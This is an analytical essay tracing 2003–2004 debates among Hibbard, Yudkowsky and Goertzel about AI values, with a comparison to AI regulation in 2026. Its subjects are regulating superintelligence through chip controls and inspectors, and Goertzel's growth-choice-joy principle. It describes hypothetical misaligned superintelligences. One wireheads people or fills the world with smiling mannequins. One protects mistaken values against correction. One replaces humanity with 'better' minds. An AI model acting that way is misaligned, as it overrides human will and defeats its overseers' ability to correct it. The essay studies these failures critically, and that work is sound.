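Hibbard's reply misreads the objection. A machine that hides its intentions until it can win a war against humanity is planning years ahead, which no simple loop could do. Hibbard had already made the point about world models in December 2002, and Yudkowsky had answered, "I confess that I don't see how this changes anything at all." The system Yudkowsky was criticizing already included a full model of the world.

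In Hibbard's own account, the model predicts what will happen and the reinforcement value scores it, so improving the model improves the predictions but does not change the scoring. If permanently altering people's brains scores best, a better model only makes the machine more certain of it. Hibbard was right that the drugs of 2003 do not bring lasting happiness, but a superintelligence could look for one that does. His point also does not apply to mannequins, which cannot build up a tolerance.

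Three days before the mannequin message, Hibbard had written, in reply to a different objection, that "values and intelligence are independent". He meant that a machine serving human happiness could be as intelligent as you like. If so, greater intelligence will not correct a badly specified value.

One defense of Hibbard is that a machine that first learns to make people happy through friendship and health might come to value those things for themselves, and continue to value them after it finds an easier way to produce smiles. People seem to acquire some of their values this way. But Hibbard had told Schoon that the elaboration he expected was "the same as the creation of subgoals" in the Institute's analysis, where subgoals have no value of their own. A machine that fit this description would drop family life as soon as something else produced the signal more reliably. Whether a real learning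 system would behave that way depends on its algorithm, which Hibbard had not specified.

In the December exchange he had also argued that the machine would foresee how any change to itself would affect its values and refuse the harmful ones. He suggested asking any sane mother whether she would modify her brain to stop loving her children. This is a fairly good answer to Yudkowsky's earlier claim that a reinforcement system would short out. But it makes the mannequin problem worse, because a machine that protects its values would protect mistaken values just as carefully.

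The baby is a poor model for the machine because a baby is born with the results of brain evolution, which include much more than a taste for warmth and milk. The machine in the draft regulation would start with only a happiness detector. Yudkowsky had made this argument in December too. He wrote that human altruism came from particular evolutionary pressures on social animals that argue about one another's motives. Designers could transfer that altruism to an AI directly, he argued, but it would not emerge from reinforcement alone. Hibbard replied that all human ethics rests on emotions, the values that reinforce human learning, and that social interaction modifies ethics. He added that human values favoring social interaction drive that interaction. In the same message he listed "social values for teamwork" among the later products of brain evolution.

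His example of his wife has the same weakness. He cares about her and can hear in her voice how she is, so he would not swap her for a doll and a tape. A machine that valued only the sound would accept the tape, just as babies accept pacifiers.

Hibbard's last argument was that the same objection would defeat any grounded definition of values, and this has some merit. Any sensor will respond to a good enough fake, and the typed words "You have been Friendly" are easier to fake than a smile. CFAI guarded against this by treating those words as evidence, which the AI would gain nothing by forging. But evidence has to be about something, and Yudkowsky needed to specify what it was about in terms a machine could use. He had admitted on 10 May that he did not have the part of the theory needed to do that.

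## May 2003: whether governments or programmers should choose a machine's values

In his critique of 9 May 2003, Hibbard thought the Institute had made a fundamental error by trusting researchers with a machine's values, because researchers would not own the machines. They would have the breakthrough ideas, and many would want AI to serve everyone. But they would publish those ideas, develop them for an employer or sell them, or a government would seize the work and forbid publication, as he said had happened with cryptography in the 1970s.

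The owners would then build their own aims into the machines. Hibbard expected people with wealth and power to see that AI would upend their position, and to use AI to protect themselves. Ordinary people usually defend their interests through political movements and elected governments, so he wanted a movement strong enough to force regulation on the owners, and an agency to monitor AI development and enforce the rules.

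### The Institute's case against regulation

Yudkowsky had argued in CFAI that Congress or a committee would enforce whatever rules sounded most plausible to its members. Every mandatory feature he had heard proposed was supposed to be "unbreakable" or "absolute", like Asimov's laws. He expected people who thought that way to see his safeguards as loopholes, because an AI that treats its programmers' orders as evidence sounds less safe than one with a rule it cannot remove.

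Yudkowsky granted that a review board could do some good without being wiser than the best researchers. If there are many leading projects, at least one may be less competent than the board, and the board can catch that project's mistakes. But it also imposes its ideas on all the others. He preferred to count on the smartest researchers to have the most advanced projects.

A few pages earlier, he had described a case where that would not be enough. If Friendliness takes most of the programming effort, a project that skips it will finish first. He thought humanity might survive this with ten leading projects but not with a hundred. That is a fairly good argument for requiring every project to do the safety work, provided that somebody can check it.

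Yudkowsky did not believe that any law could be both verifiable in court and sufficient to guarantee a Friendly AI. The Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organization, recommended that self-replicating devices encrypt their blueprints so that any copying error would scramble them. An inspector can verify that, but it is much harder to verify that programmers have been honest with themselves when they explain their intentions to an AI. Yudkowsky compared a Friendliness law to a law requiring programs to be modular, or made of self-contained parts. A programmer who does not understand modularity will write code that only looks modular.

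Few safety laws guarantee safety. Cars were one of Hibbard's examples, and car safety laws save lives even though people still die in crashes. Yudkowsky set a higher standard because he thought a single failure could kill everyone.

### Accident or conflict of interest

In his reply of 10 May, Yudkowsky wrote that few people want to destroy the world and that the problem is people doing it by accident. He agreed that the largest computers were the most dangerous, but his reason was that they might let people who did not understand what they were doing build an AI by brute force. If a company tried to make such a machine pursue profit, he argued, the machine would do something else and destroy the company along with everyone else. He wrote that people competing to choose an AI's values were "fighting over who gets to commit suicide".

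Yudkowsky also argued that a team with the necessary skill would have no reason to fight. Anyone who could give an AI any set of values could give it values that represent humanity, and he thought fair methods would be easy to devise once a working design existed. The AI would have to be capable of moral improvement. He noted that women and black people were excluded from voting in the United States at the start of the twentieth century, and assumed that later generations would find his own time barbaric too. He thought it as unfair for one civilization to fix its morals for the next billion years as for one person to do so.

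But people who can instill fair values may not choose to. Yudkowsky found it hard to believe that anyone with the necessary understanding would use it for something "so small and mean" as profit or military power. He also expected such a person to understand the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two people who each pursue their own advantage end up worse off than if they had cooperated. This was a guess about the character of a few inventors, and it did not address Hibbard's main concern, their employers. An employer can hire someone who understands the method, or copy it once it works. Yudkowsky replied that the Institute was a nonprofit, that he was not for sale, and that he controlled only his own choices.

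The argument about accidents is stronger, but it applies only while the technical problem of reliably giving a machine values is unsolved. Until it is solved, a vote on which values to give a machine can't determine the values it ends up with. After that, the machine's owner can choose its values, and the public has a reason to want a say.

### Six assumptions

Yudkowsky thought Hibbard's politics rested on a different model of AI. He listed six assumptions behind that model and rejected all of them. Hibbard replied the next day and denied holding several of them.

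| Assumption Yudkowsky attributed to Hibbard | Hibbard's answer |
|---|---|
| AIs are powerful tools that amplify their users' short-term goals. | He never said "short-term". Understanding long-term effects is a key property of intelligence. |
| An AI's power is proportional to its computing resources, and everyone has much the same theory. | Power depends on hardware and on efficient algorithms. Powerful organizations will get hold of the essential algorithms. |
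| There is no seed AI, hard takeoff or "first" AI, and everyone's machines improve at about the same rate. | "Where did this come from?" His book covers the evolution of AI and the training of young AIs. |
| Anyone can make an AI that does anything, because AI morality is an easy problem. | He never said that building safe AI is easy. |
| Government workers can look at a design and tell whether it is safe. | People already expect them to do this for nuclear power. It will not be simple, but without it AI will be unsafe. |
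| Officials can understand the design choices that matter to society, and the conflict of interest over them matters more than the developers' greater competence. | Some organizations will want AIs that serve them at others' expense. An AI built for profit may empower only its owners, and one built for military victory may kill many people. |

Hibbard's comparison with nuclear power is weaker than it looks, because reactor inspectors work from well-understood physics, while in 2003 nobody inside or outside government knew how to tell a safe superintelligence from an unsafe one. Hibbard did mention, though, that Americans had stopped building nuclear plants because of doubts about safety. An inspector who cannot tell whether a design is safe can still refuse to approve it until the designers show that it is.

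Yudkowsky said he was not worried about powerful organizations' programs that had major social effects but could not rapidly improve themselves. If officials could understand the choices involved in those programs, he might "write it off as ordinary politics".

### Goertzel's diagnosis

On 23 May Goertzel suggested that the main division was between people who thought a hard takeoff was reasonably likely and people who expected a soft one. A soft takeoff leaves time for peer review and government regulation, which Hibbard was writing about. Much of the Institute's writing was more relevant to a hard takeoff. Goertzel expected something "semi-hard", which he did not find very reassuring.

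Hibbard replied on 26 May that intelligence would eventually rise very fast, but only years or decades after the first intelligent machines, which might be decades away. He thought no current research was making real progress on grounding, and that solving it would take much faster computers. The machines would then need a lot of experience to learn good judgment, as higher animals generally take longer to mature than lower ones. He did not expect anyone to keep such machines secret for long in a wealthy, open society full of whistleblowers.

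He saw three possible policies. Governments could ban AI, as Joy wanted, which he considered technically impossible. They could leave it unregulated, as the Institute and most SL4 members preferred, but he did not think a frightened public would accept that. Or they could regulate it. He admitted that regulation would come too late if the takeoff left no time to react.

The regulation Hibbard wanted would be hard to time even in a slow takeoff. He thought regulating AI research in 2003 would be counterproductive, and that political pressure to regulate would not be serious until machines showed real intelligence. Yet in 2002 he had warned that a superintelligent machine might dominate the debate over its own regulation. The public would therefore have to act after machines became impressive but before they became very persuasive, and his plan needed that period to last for years.

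Goertzel's diagnosis explains why one side thought about laws and the other about getting the first machine exactly right, but it does not explain the whole dispute. Inspectors would have more time in a slow takeoff, but they would still need to know what to look for, and the fault Yudkowsky found in Hibbard's design might stay hidden throughout. Conflicts of interest would remain even in a fast takeoff, because somebody would still own the first machine.

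### Hibbard's answers to objections

In the same message of 26 May, Hibbard answered objections that people on the mailing lists had raised. Some thought government employees were too stupid to understand AI designs. Hibbard pointed to the scientists of the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, as a counterexample, and said that designers would have to satisfy the regulators.

Others feared that regulation would slow honest projects and let outlaws win, much as CFAI had argued about a ban. Hibbard answered that regulation would slow outlaws too, because they would have to hide their computers, staff and network use. He also imagined a federal project with resources no outlaw could match. The US federal budget was then about $2.3 trillion, including $0.4 trillion for defense, and he thought a frightened public might support spending on that scale. His answer works only if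 building AI takes a lot of hardware and many people.

Hibbard accepted that an outlaw AI might also attack the world with self-replicating nanotechnology, but he thought regulation would add little to that risk. He put the probability of unsafe AI without regulation "close to 1.0". Much of his case depends on this estimate, but he gave no calculation for it.

He called countries that refused to regulate "a disturbing problem". He hoped that democracies would learn to cooperate, that other forms of government would gradually disappear, and that the democracies' greater wealth would let them build a safe AI first. That hope looks less realistic now. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its draft treaty on superintelligence, the United States and China lead the world in AI by a substantial margin.

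Some worried that AIs would design successors too complex for human regulators to understand. Hibbard proposed letting safe AIs check one another's designs. This could catch engineering errors, but a machine with a mistaken idea of happiness would approve another machine that shared it.

One objection was that some designs do not use reinforcement values at all. He replied that every intelligent system is fundamentally trying to learn behaviors that satisfy some values. Even if he was right, a court would still have to identify those values in a program whose designers had never written them down.

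### The draft regulation

Yudkowsky said that no one had yet met his challenge to name an enforceable regulation that would improve the chances of a safe outcome. In his draft of 29 May, Hibbard said that he had no experience of politics, law or security and did not know exactly how to regulate AI, but that he favored regulation because AI would probably be unsafe without it.

Hibbard's rule covered any artifact that learns, meaning that its responses to inputs change over time, and can perform at least N mathematical operations per second. Such a machine's only initial reinforcement value would be human happiness, as the expert-trained recognizer detected it. Hibbard guessed from various experts' opinions that N should be about 10¹⁵. He wanted it low enough that machines below it could not far exceed human intelligence, but high enough to exempt ordinary programs. Most weather models would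 be exempt anyway because they do not learn, and harmless learning programs that needed more computing power could apply for an exemption and submit to inspection.

In the strict version, only a government project could develop learning machines above the limit. It would resemble the Manhattan Project, with contractors and competing designs, and its huge budget would draw talented people away from illegal work. The National Academies of Engineering and Science would oversee the review of every design. In the looser version, the government could also license outside projects. Inspectors would join their design teams, and the designers would have to prove that they complied.

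Hibbard proposed to catch illegal projects through their chips, which are everywhere but come from relatively few factories. Technology companies were already discussing building copyright protection into every chip. He opposed that, but thought a similar mechanism could serve AI safety. Every chip above N/M operations per second, where M was 1,000 or 10,000, would contain a device that detected when it was part of a large cluster working on one tightly connected problem. Without an inspection certificate, the chip would stop working. Alternatively, the government could ban open sales of such chips and allow them only in inspected server centers.

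Police would also recruit informers, since an ambitious AI project needs many experts, who may feud or take bribes. Treaties would prohibit military use of learning machines above N, and an international body like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) would coordinate inspections. These arrangements would last only until superintelligence emerged. The machines, which he hoped would be safe, would then take over enforcement.

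He listed some ways the plan could fail. Quantum computing might let anyone with $100 million build machines vastly faster than N. Goertzel's Novamente might reach human-level intelligence at only 10¹¹ operations per second. Saddam Hussein might buy a million PlayStation 2 consoles and hire brilliant designers. A PlayStation 2 performs about 6 × 10⁹ operations per second, so a million of them would together run at about six times N, but each console is far below the limit at which a chip would need the device.

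Hibbard had met the demand for a specific rule, and an inspector could check it more easily than anything in CFAI. Finding out which algorithm supplies a machine's reward is easier than finding out whether its programmers have deceived themselves. But the rule might not improve anyone's chances, because drugs or tiny mannequins would satisfy its definition of happiness. That objection applies only to the required value. The rest of the plan, including the inspectors, chip controls and treaties, could help enforce a law that required a better value or banned such machines.

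### The charge of contempt for democracy

In his reply to the draft, Yudkowsky attacked the idea of putting such decisions to a legislature. "There is no divine right of democracy," he wrote, adding that democracy does not make anyone infallible. He said Congress was dangerous because it could not understand how little it knew, and he cited Hibbard's draft as an example of the fatal mistakes that would follow. A week earlier, another participant, Samantha Atkins, had written more bluntly that most Americans believed in demons, could not find Iraq on a map and barely understood simple algebra, and that the masses did not deserve Hibbard's faith in them.

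Hibbard thanked Yudkowsky for his honesty and said people would have to decide whether they trusted their elected representatives or the Institute. He later used his website to accuse the Institute's side of contempt for the democratic process and the general public, which reminded him of his debates with Marxists in the 1960s and 1970s. He wrote that movements claiming to serve humanity while despising ordinary people always cause misery when they get power.

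The charge fits Atkins's message better than Yudkowsky's. Yudkowsky was right that winning an election does not give a person technical knowledge, and his design was meant to give everyone's moral views equal weight. But Hibbard's argument did not depend on voters being experts. A patient can refuse an operation even if she knows far less medicine than her surgeon. Hibbard had ended the draft with a section on the consent of the governed, where he argued that people resist changes forced on them, and that anyone who respects humanity enough to want it safe should also ask for its consent.

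CFAI had warned that "I have a bright idea, so give me power over others" rarely works well as a social process. Yudkowsky meant this as an argument against regulators, but it applies at least as well to a small private team that plans to build a machine with power over everyone, however fair the team intends to be.

Hibbard was still making this argument three years later. In *the Singularity Summit and regulation of AI*, an email about a public conference, Hibbard (2006) complained that none of the speakers seemed likely to argue for regulating intelligent machines. James Hughes, whom he had suggested as a speaker, agreed that regulation had received too little attention. The same day, in *a question for Eliezer Yudkowsky*, Hibbard (2006) asked whether the Institute meant to build AI before anyone else and have it take over the world before governments could react. If it didn't, he wanted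 to know how anyone would enforce Yudkowsky's design without a government.

### The draft's numbers on current hardware

No computer in 2003 could reach the limit of 10¹⁵ operations per second. Hibbard illustrated his point about large facilities with a photograph of Japan's Earth Simulator, then the world's fastest supercomputer, which ran at 4 × 10¹³ operations per second, one twenty-fifth of the limit.

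A single chip now reaches N. Nvidia's H100, a data-center processor introduced in 2022, performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in AI training, and its successor, the B200, is more than twice as fast. But the draft does not specify how precise an operation has to be, and in the 64-bit arithmetic used to rank supercomputers, the H100 reaches only about a fifteenth of N.

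The limit for individual chips, which is 10¹² operations per second if M is 1,000 and 10¹¹ if M is 10,000, is even more outdated. Hibbard thought chip technology would stop improving at roughly 10¹², and that this was plenty for pictures and sound. MIRI puts the H100 at 3 to 10 times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware, which makes a typical PC at least 100 times too fast for the looser limit. Apple rated the neural-network processor in its 2023 iPhone 15 Pro at 35 trillion operations per second, which is 35 times the looser limit and 350 times the stricter one. The built-in device might not bother a phone's owner, because it would act only in large clusters, but a ban on open sales would take the phone off the market.

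A legislature could raise the numbers, but it would have to keep raising them as chips improved, while better algorithms reduced the computing power a dangerous machine would need.

### Counterparts in 2026

Newer rules are mostly based on the total computation used to train a model instead of the speed of the machine. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Its developer must then notify the European Commission, assess the risks and reduce them. A machine running at Hibbard's limit would need about 317 years to perform that many operations, so owning one fast chip does not trigger these duties.

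Hibbard's chip controls have a partial counterpart in the United States, which since October 2022 has required licenses to export advanced AI chips to China. These rules use performance limits, as his did, but restrict only foreign buyers. The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, came closer to Hibbard's built-in device by calling for export-controlled chips to have some way of verifying their location.

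Hibbard's embedded inspectors have a much weaker counterpart in the White House accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight that six companies signed in September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. The vice president presented it as a way of working with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026). The companies later agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026), but the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. Hibbard's inspectors would have answered to the government, and a project that failed to convince them would have had no license.

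The closest match to Hibbard's enforcement plan is a draft treaty from his old opponents at MIRI. It would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require monitoring above 10²². Owners would have to move any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, into monitored facilities. That threshold is about 16 times Hibbard's N. Like Hibbard, MIRI would take advantage of how few companies can make advanced chips, put inspectors on site and borrow from the IAEA. MIRI would protect whistleblowers, whereas Hibbard would have paid informers. The treaty would also restrict research on more efficient training and on training spread across many locations, which addresses the gaps Hibbard illustrated with Novamente and the PlayStations.

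For countries that refuse to sign, the MIRI Technical Governance Team relies on a coalition that controls chips, factories and cloud access. This is a firmer answer than Hibbard's hope that such countries would become democracies. But the treaty's supporters share his main difficulty, a lack of political will. Scher, Abecassis and Barnett (2026) acknowledge in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that the will for it does not yet exist. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published online to accompany Yudkowsky's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, opens with a disclaimer much like Hibbard's, that its writers are not policymakers and do not know international law well.

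In 2001 Yudkowsky dismissed the idea of a worldwide halt to AI development, asking to see the world give up nuclear weapons first, but the Institute he helped build now cites nuclear treaties as precedents for such a halt. Hibbard described three policies in 2003: no regulation, regulation and prohibition. The Institute has moved from the first to the third without first adopting regulation, which Hibbard favored.

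The treaty, the accord, the export controls and the European threshold do not specify what a machine must value. China's 2023 interim measures on generative AI come closer, since they require AI services to uphold "core socialist values". But they govern what a service produces, whereas Hibbard wanted to set the signal a machine learns from. They also show why he insisted on democratic control, since a government could use the power to prescribe a machine's values to impose its own.

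## February 2004: growth, choice and joy as values for a superintelligence

Hibbard's machine had only one thing to value, and Yudkowsky's examples of the drug and the mannequins both relied on that. *Encouraging a Positive Transcension* (Goertzel, 2004), dated 17 February 2004, less than nine months after that exchange, proposed giving a superintelligence three values. Goertzel took the word "transcension" from a Damien Broderick novel and used it to mean a fundamental change in the nature of life and mind that technology brings about. He thought the change would very probably come too fast for humans to follow, but he meant most of his argument to apply to a slow one too.

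He wanted to know what would make such a change good when the minds living through it might not be human. The values had to be abstract enough to apply to minds unlike ours, but specific enough to rule something out.

### From a long list to a short one

Goertzel had tried a longer list two years earlier. In March 2002, *Novamente goal system* (Goertzel, 2002) described how his program could imitate Yudkowsky's design. A goal called MaximizeFriendliness would constantly receive activation, and the program would keep trying to represent its other goals as parts of that one. By May he had decided to put more general values at the top.

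In the May essay, Goertzel separated basic values from the rules that follow from them. For most people, valuing human life is basic, and valuing life in general is weaker and largely separate. An AI might instead have "value life" as its basic value and protecting humans as one rule among many, on a level with protecting cows. His own list included new patterns, diversity, life, happiness and compassion. It also included the AI's own health, because his prototypes had to treat using up all available memory as bad without first working out why a crash would be bad for the universe.

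In *Ethical theories*, posted to the SL4 list on 31 January 2004, Goertzel (2004) asked for a way to judge whole ethical systems instead of single acts. He was thinking of Imre Lakatos, a philosopher of science who judged research programmes by how they develop over time, because a single theory is hard to assess outside its programme. Goertzel could think of three marks of a good ethical system: it goes with science that is making progress, the people living under it would endorse it in free discussion, and it helps them grow psychologically. He hoped for "something more interesting", partly because he expected a superhuman AI to develop an ethics unlike any human one and wanted a way to tell whether it was good. The essay appeared seventeen days later.

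### Deriving the principle

Goertzel began with what he called Cosmic Hedonism, the view that only the total happiness in the cosmos matters. Nobody has a precise definition of happiness, but he thought a machine could first work one out and then maximize happiness by that definition.

Even a perfect definition would not solve what he called the problem of the "universal orgasm". The best possible universe might be "a single massive wave of universal orgasmic joy", with no intelligence, life or humanity left in it. The joy would be real, unlike that of Yudkowsky's mannequins, which only looked happy, and the machine would have made no mistake.

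Goertzel therefore added growth, which he interpreted as an increase in the amount and complexity of patterns in the universe. Under his Principle of Joyous Growth, a machine would maximize happiness and growth together. Constant, featureless ecstasy would not satisfy the principle because it produces nothing new. Goertzel noted one exception, which is that an ecstasy in which the amount of pattern keeps increasing would satisfy it. It is not obvious that the principle should exclude this outcome, since an endlessly inventive and ecstatic mind is a much less bleak prospect than an unchanging one.

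The principle of Joyous Growth is dangerous for humans. Goertzel wrote that humans are far from maximally happy and are "basically begging to be transcended". A machine following this principle could painlessly kill people who were unhappy or not productive enough and replace them with better minds.

That led him to the third value, choice, and to the Principle of Voluntary Joyous Growth: "Maximize happiness, growth and choice". Sentient beings should be able to decide their own destiny, even if they choose unhappiness or stagnation. Adding choice gives weight to the wishes of a woman who would rather grow old in an ordinary body than become cleverer and more cheerful. Goertzel admitted that "choice" is as hard to define as "happiness". He recommended the philosopher Daniel Dennett's book *Freedom Evolves* for its treatment of free will but gave no definition of his own.

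People want incompatible things, so no machine could grant every choice. Goertzel's rule was that when choices conflict, the machine should side with the being whose choice will lead to more happiness and growth in the universe.

### Putting numbers on the three values

A machine usually cannot maximize several quantities at once. Goertzel said that in practice it would have to maximize a weighted average of them, and that different weights would lead to different outcomes. He did not propose any weights.

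The weights given to growth, choice and joy can change which future a machine prefers. In an invented example, a machine rates possible futures from 0 to 10 on each value. Universal ecstasy gets 10 for joy and 0 for both growth and choice, while a mixed world gets 6 for all three. With equal weights, the mixed world wins by 6 to 3.3. If joy has a weight of 0.8 and the others 0.1 each, ecstasy wins by 8 to 6. The mixed world scores 6 whatever the weights are, so ecstasy wins whenever joy has more than 0.6 of the total weight.

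The table adds two other futures that worried Goertzel. In one, a machine has replaced humanity with happier and more creative minds without asking. In the other, everyone has chosen to withdraw into a private video game, where they are miserable and never change.

| Future | Joy | Growth | Choice | Equal weights | Weights 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | Weights 0.25, 0.25, 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal ecstasy | 10 | 0 | 0 | 3.3 | 8 | 2.5 |
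| Humanity replaced | 10 | 10 | 0 | 6.7 | 9 | 5 |
| Private game worlds | 0 | 0 | 10 | 3.3 | 1 | 5 |
| Mixed world | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

Equal weights prevent the ecstasy but not the replacement of humanity. Preventing both requires giving choice more than 0.4 of the weight, but if it gets more than 0.6, the private game worlds score highest. The exact limits depend on the invented scores, but a similar conflict will arise whenever the bad futures score very highly in one or two respects.

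The scale is also arbitrary. If joy has no natural maximum, a machine might create a future that scores 20 for joy and zero for growth and choice. Even with equal weights, that future would average 6.7 and beat the mixed world's 6. Multiplying the scores instead of averaging them would only partly help. A future with no growth or choice would then score zero however much joy it had, but one with joy at 1,000 and the other two at 1 would score 1,000, against 216 for the mixed world.

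Adding values therefore makes the degenerate outcomes less likely to rank highest, but doesn't exclude them. To exclude them, a designer would have to set minimum levels of growth and choice that no amount of joy could offset, and Goertzel's principle has none.

### Whose choice counts

The table gives the replacement of humanity a zero for choice, which favors Goertzel, because the new minds might be perfectly free. If the machine adds up all the choice in the universe, killing one unwilling person and creating two free ones counts as an improvement. The replacement would then score 10 on all three values and rank first under any weights.

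Goertzel clearly did not intend this. He wrote that valuing choice gives a machine a reason not to dissolve "bad" minds and an urge to help them grow instead. But the machine would act this way only if it counted overriding a living being's will as a loss that later beings could not offset. An instruction to maximize choice does not include that rule about how to treat beings who already exist.

The rule for conflicts is a bigger problem. It gives a sensible answer when one man wants to burn down a library and another wants to read in it. But if humans want to keep the Earth as it is, and a superintelligence wants to turn it into computers for trillions of joyful, inventive minds, the superintelligence's choice leads to more happiness and growth. The rule therefore favors the superintelligence, as it would in nearly every dispute between a human and a much greater mind. Goertzel wrote that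 even if the machines found a better use for our matter, they would still respect our choices and figure them into the equation, but figuring a choice into an equation is much weaker than respecting it.

The principle handles the euphoria drug in Yudkowsky's 2003 objection better than Hibbard's draft does. Forcing the drug on people would reduce choice, and leaving them in a stupor would reduce growth, but neither would count as a loss under Hibbard's draft. A persuasive machine could still talk people into wanting the drug, and the short statement of the principle does not distinguish a free choice from one that someone has engineered.

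### Why compassion was left out

In 2002 Goertzel called compassion "particularly critical" and thought it the key to getting AIs to treat humans well. He did not want machines to feel about humans as most humans feel about cows and sheep. In 2004 he still considered compassion the root of all ethics in a sense, but he wanted the smallest set of principles and concluded that compassion would follow from growth, choice and joy. He argued that beings that respect one another's choices and want to spread joy and growth will be kind, because kindness is generally a good way to get others to contribute.

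Goertzel thought the same thing had happened in human evolution. Each member of a small tribe benefits from keeping the others alive and healthy, whether or not they are relatives, because they can help in return. This produces a moderate amount of compassion, and he expected his principle to do the same.

The argument holds between beings that need each other, but it gives a superintelligence little reason to be kind to people who have almost nothing to contribute, which was the situation he had worried about in 2002.

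Goertzel (2004) returned to the subject that October in *Universal Ethics*, where he treated a mind as a bundle of patterns that tend to perpetuate themselves. Such a mind will favor other minds that contain many of the same patterns, which he thought explained why people feel most compassion for those who resemble them. It will also favor minds it has long been involved with, because they have formed patterns together.

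On this view, someone who values freedom, growth and joy should favor some compassion, but less than the maximum. Perfect compassion would preserve every existing pattern, which in a finite universe would leave no room for new ones. It would also conflict with freedom, since people must be able to choose evil to some extent, at least toward themselves. Only joy is compatible with unlimited compassion, and joy alone leads back to his starting point, "a pulsing field of radiant bliss".

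Goertzel saw little hope that an immensely powerful AI would care more than a little about keeping humans in existence. He suggested giving it a universe so big that it would not need our room, so that a little care would be enough. This suggestion fits poorly with his second value, growth. Under his definition of growth, more pattern is always better, so an AI that maximized growth would have a use for any amount of room.

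### The value of keeping things

Philip Sutton, who read a draft of the February essay, pointed out that it gave no value to preserving what already exists. Goertzel called this value Nostalgia and said he had left it out because it did not matter much to him. He saw no intrinsic value in maintaining the past. He was attached to his family, his pets, his Jimi Hendrix CDs and pinon pine trees, but thought it enough that he could choose to keep them.

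He expected few conflicts between Growth and Nostalgia, since most of the universe is probably not very important to anyone. The two would conflict only in a "full" universe, where every bit of matter belonged to a pattern that somebody cherished, and in that case he would favor Growth.

This was a change from 2002, when he had made Novamente's pleasure signal depend partly on preserving old patterns that had been valuable to the system. Under the new principle, something is preserved only if a living being wants it or it happens to serve joy or growth, so a forest that nobody visits is not protected for its own sake.

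### Giving choice priority, or taking it away

Goertzel also considered a version that puts choice first, which he called Joyous Growth Biased Voluntarism. Minds get what they choose wherever possible, and joy and growth matter only when minds' choices conflict. He was put off by the possibility that everyone might choose to live alone in their own simulated world. No conflicts would then arise, so they could stay unhappy and refuse to grow forever. He preferred the more flexible principle, in which joy and growth always count for something.

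This version would not help humans in the dispute over the Earth, even though it seems to protect them better. It settles conflicts by joy and growth, just as Voluntary Joyous Growth does, so the superintelligence would win again. The two principles differ mainly when a choice affects nobody else. For example, the choice-first version lets a hermit be miserable, while under Voluntary Joyous Growth a large enough gain in happiness could justify interfering with him.

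Human Preservationism goes further than either in protecting the species, but it allows less freedom. It requires the human race to continue even if every human wants to become something else. Goertzel found this consistent but knew of no serious transhumanist who held it. He was willing to imagine humanity deciding that its matter could serve a better purpose and gracefully ending its own existence. He called this the "Tao of Speciecide" and said that if a species really wanted it, compassion would mean allowing it. He also said that he was being intentionally outrageous and would never act against his own species.

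Goertzel took a milder form of preservation, Cautious Developmentalism, more seriously. It would keep human life much as it is and allow only slow, careful research into anything that might transform it. He imagined that a "Singularity Steward", or "AI Big Brother", would enforce this. The Steward would be an AI somewhat smarter than humans, with stability as its main goal. It would search surveillance data for people developing dangerous technologies, and perhaps scan their brains. The Steward and the vast majority of humans would have to agree to any move toward Transcension. Goertzel thought the Steward would be much easier to build than a self-improving AI with good values, because its designers would want it to stay the same.

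Goertzel drew a comparison with Jack Williamson's novel *The Humanoids*, whose robots place infinite value on human happiness and none on human will. The robots are a second example of how pursuing a single value can go wrong, even when humanity survives. Goertzel thought a Steward could value free will at least as much as happiness and interfere only to prevent a likely catastrophe.

Goertzel voted for Voluntary Joyous Growth, but at the end of the essay he admitted to strong inclinations toward both the choice-first version, which gives people's choices priority, and pure Joyous Growth, which gives them no weight. He ruled out plain ecstasy, remarking that "Metaqualia's eternal orgasm", a reference to a poster on SL4, did not appeal to him so much.

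### "Find rules that will be accepted"

Rafal Smigrodzki, another participant on SL4, offered a principle with even less content. In *RE: Ethical theories*, his contribution to Goertzel's January discussion, Smigrodzki (2004) looked for a way to assess ethical systems that did not depend on the assessor's own desires. He took science as his model. He suggested that the overall aim of science is to create conjectures that come true, and that the corresponding aim for ethics is to "formulate rules which will be accepted".

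Smigrodzki called this "predictive ethics". It forecasts what people will come to regard as right, as a scientist forecasts any other event. In his view, a system whose rules gain wide and stable acceptance is better than one whose rules people reject, and rules also count as rejected if the people who follow them die out. He said this reasoning helped lead him to volitionism, the idea that the best rules come from careful study of what sentient beings want.

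Goertzel restated the rule as "Find rules that will be accepted" and argued that it is very close to his own principle. Only minds with wills can accept a rule, so there must be a community of such minds, which brings in choice. If happiness is the state of a mind that gets to decide enough of its own destiny, a community living under rules it accepts will be happy. But people accept bad rules out of ignorance, stupidity or self-delusion. To prevent this, the community must keep gaining knowledge, intelligence and self-awareness, which is a kind of growth, though in minds rather than in the universe at large.

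Goertzel's derivation is ingenious, but most of its results come from ideas he added himself. If a tyrant kills everyone who objects to his laws, the survivors accept them, and if his regime lasts, it satisfies Smigrodzki's first wording. Goertzel added the demand for better-informed minds, and he conceded that Smigrodzki might not want it. The addition is still useful because it rules out choices that a machine obtains by keeping people ignorant. The short form of Voluntary Joyous Growth has no such test.

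Smigrodzki responded with an even more abstract version of his rule, which required only that rules achieve their own stated goals when people follow them. Goertzel pointed out that this would admit a consistent set of rules that only the occasional psychopath had ever accepted. He concluded that the first version had implicitly depended on choice, through the word "accepted", and that the new version no longer did.

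### Building it, and deciding to

Goertzel planned to put the three values into Novamente in two ways. Programmers would give them to the system as explicit goals and teach it specific ethical rules consistent with them. They would also build the values into the way it thinks. For example, the process that forms new concepts would be rewarded for producing one that contained a lot of new pattern, or that tended to make the system feel good when it thought about it. He argued that choice was already in the design, because the program consists of many agents that make their own decisions within limits.

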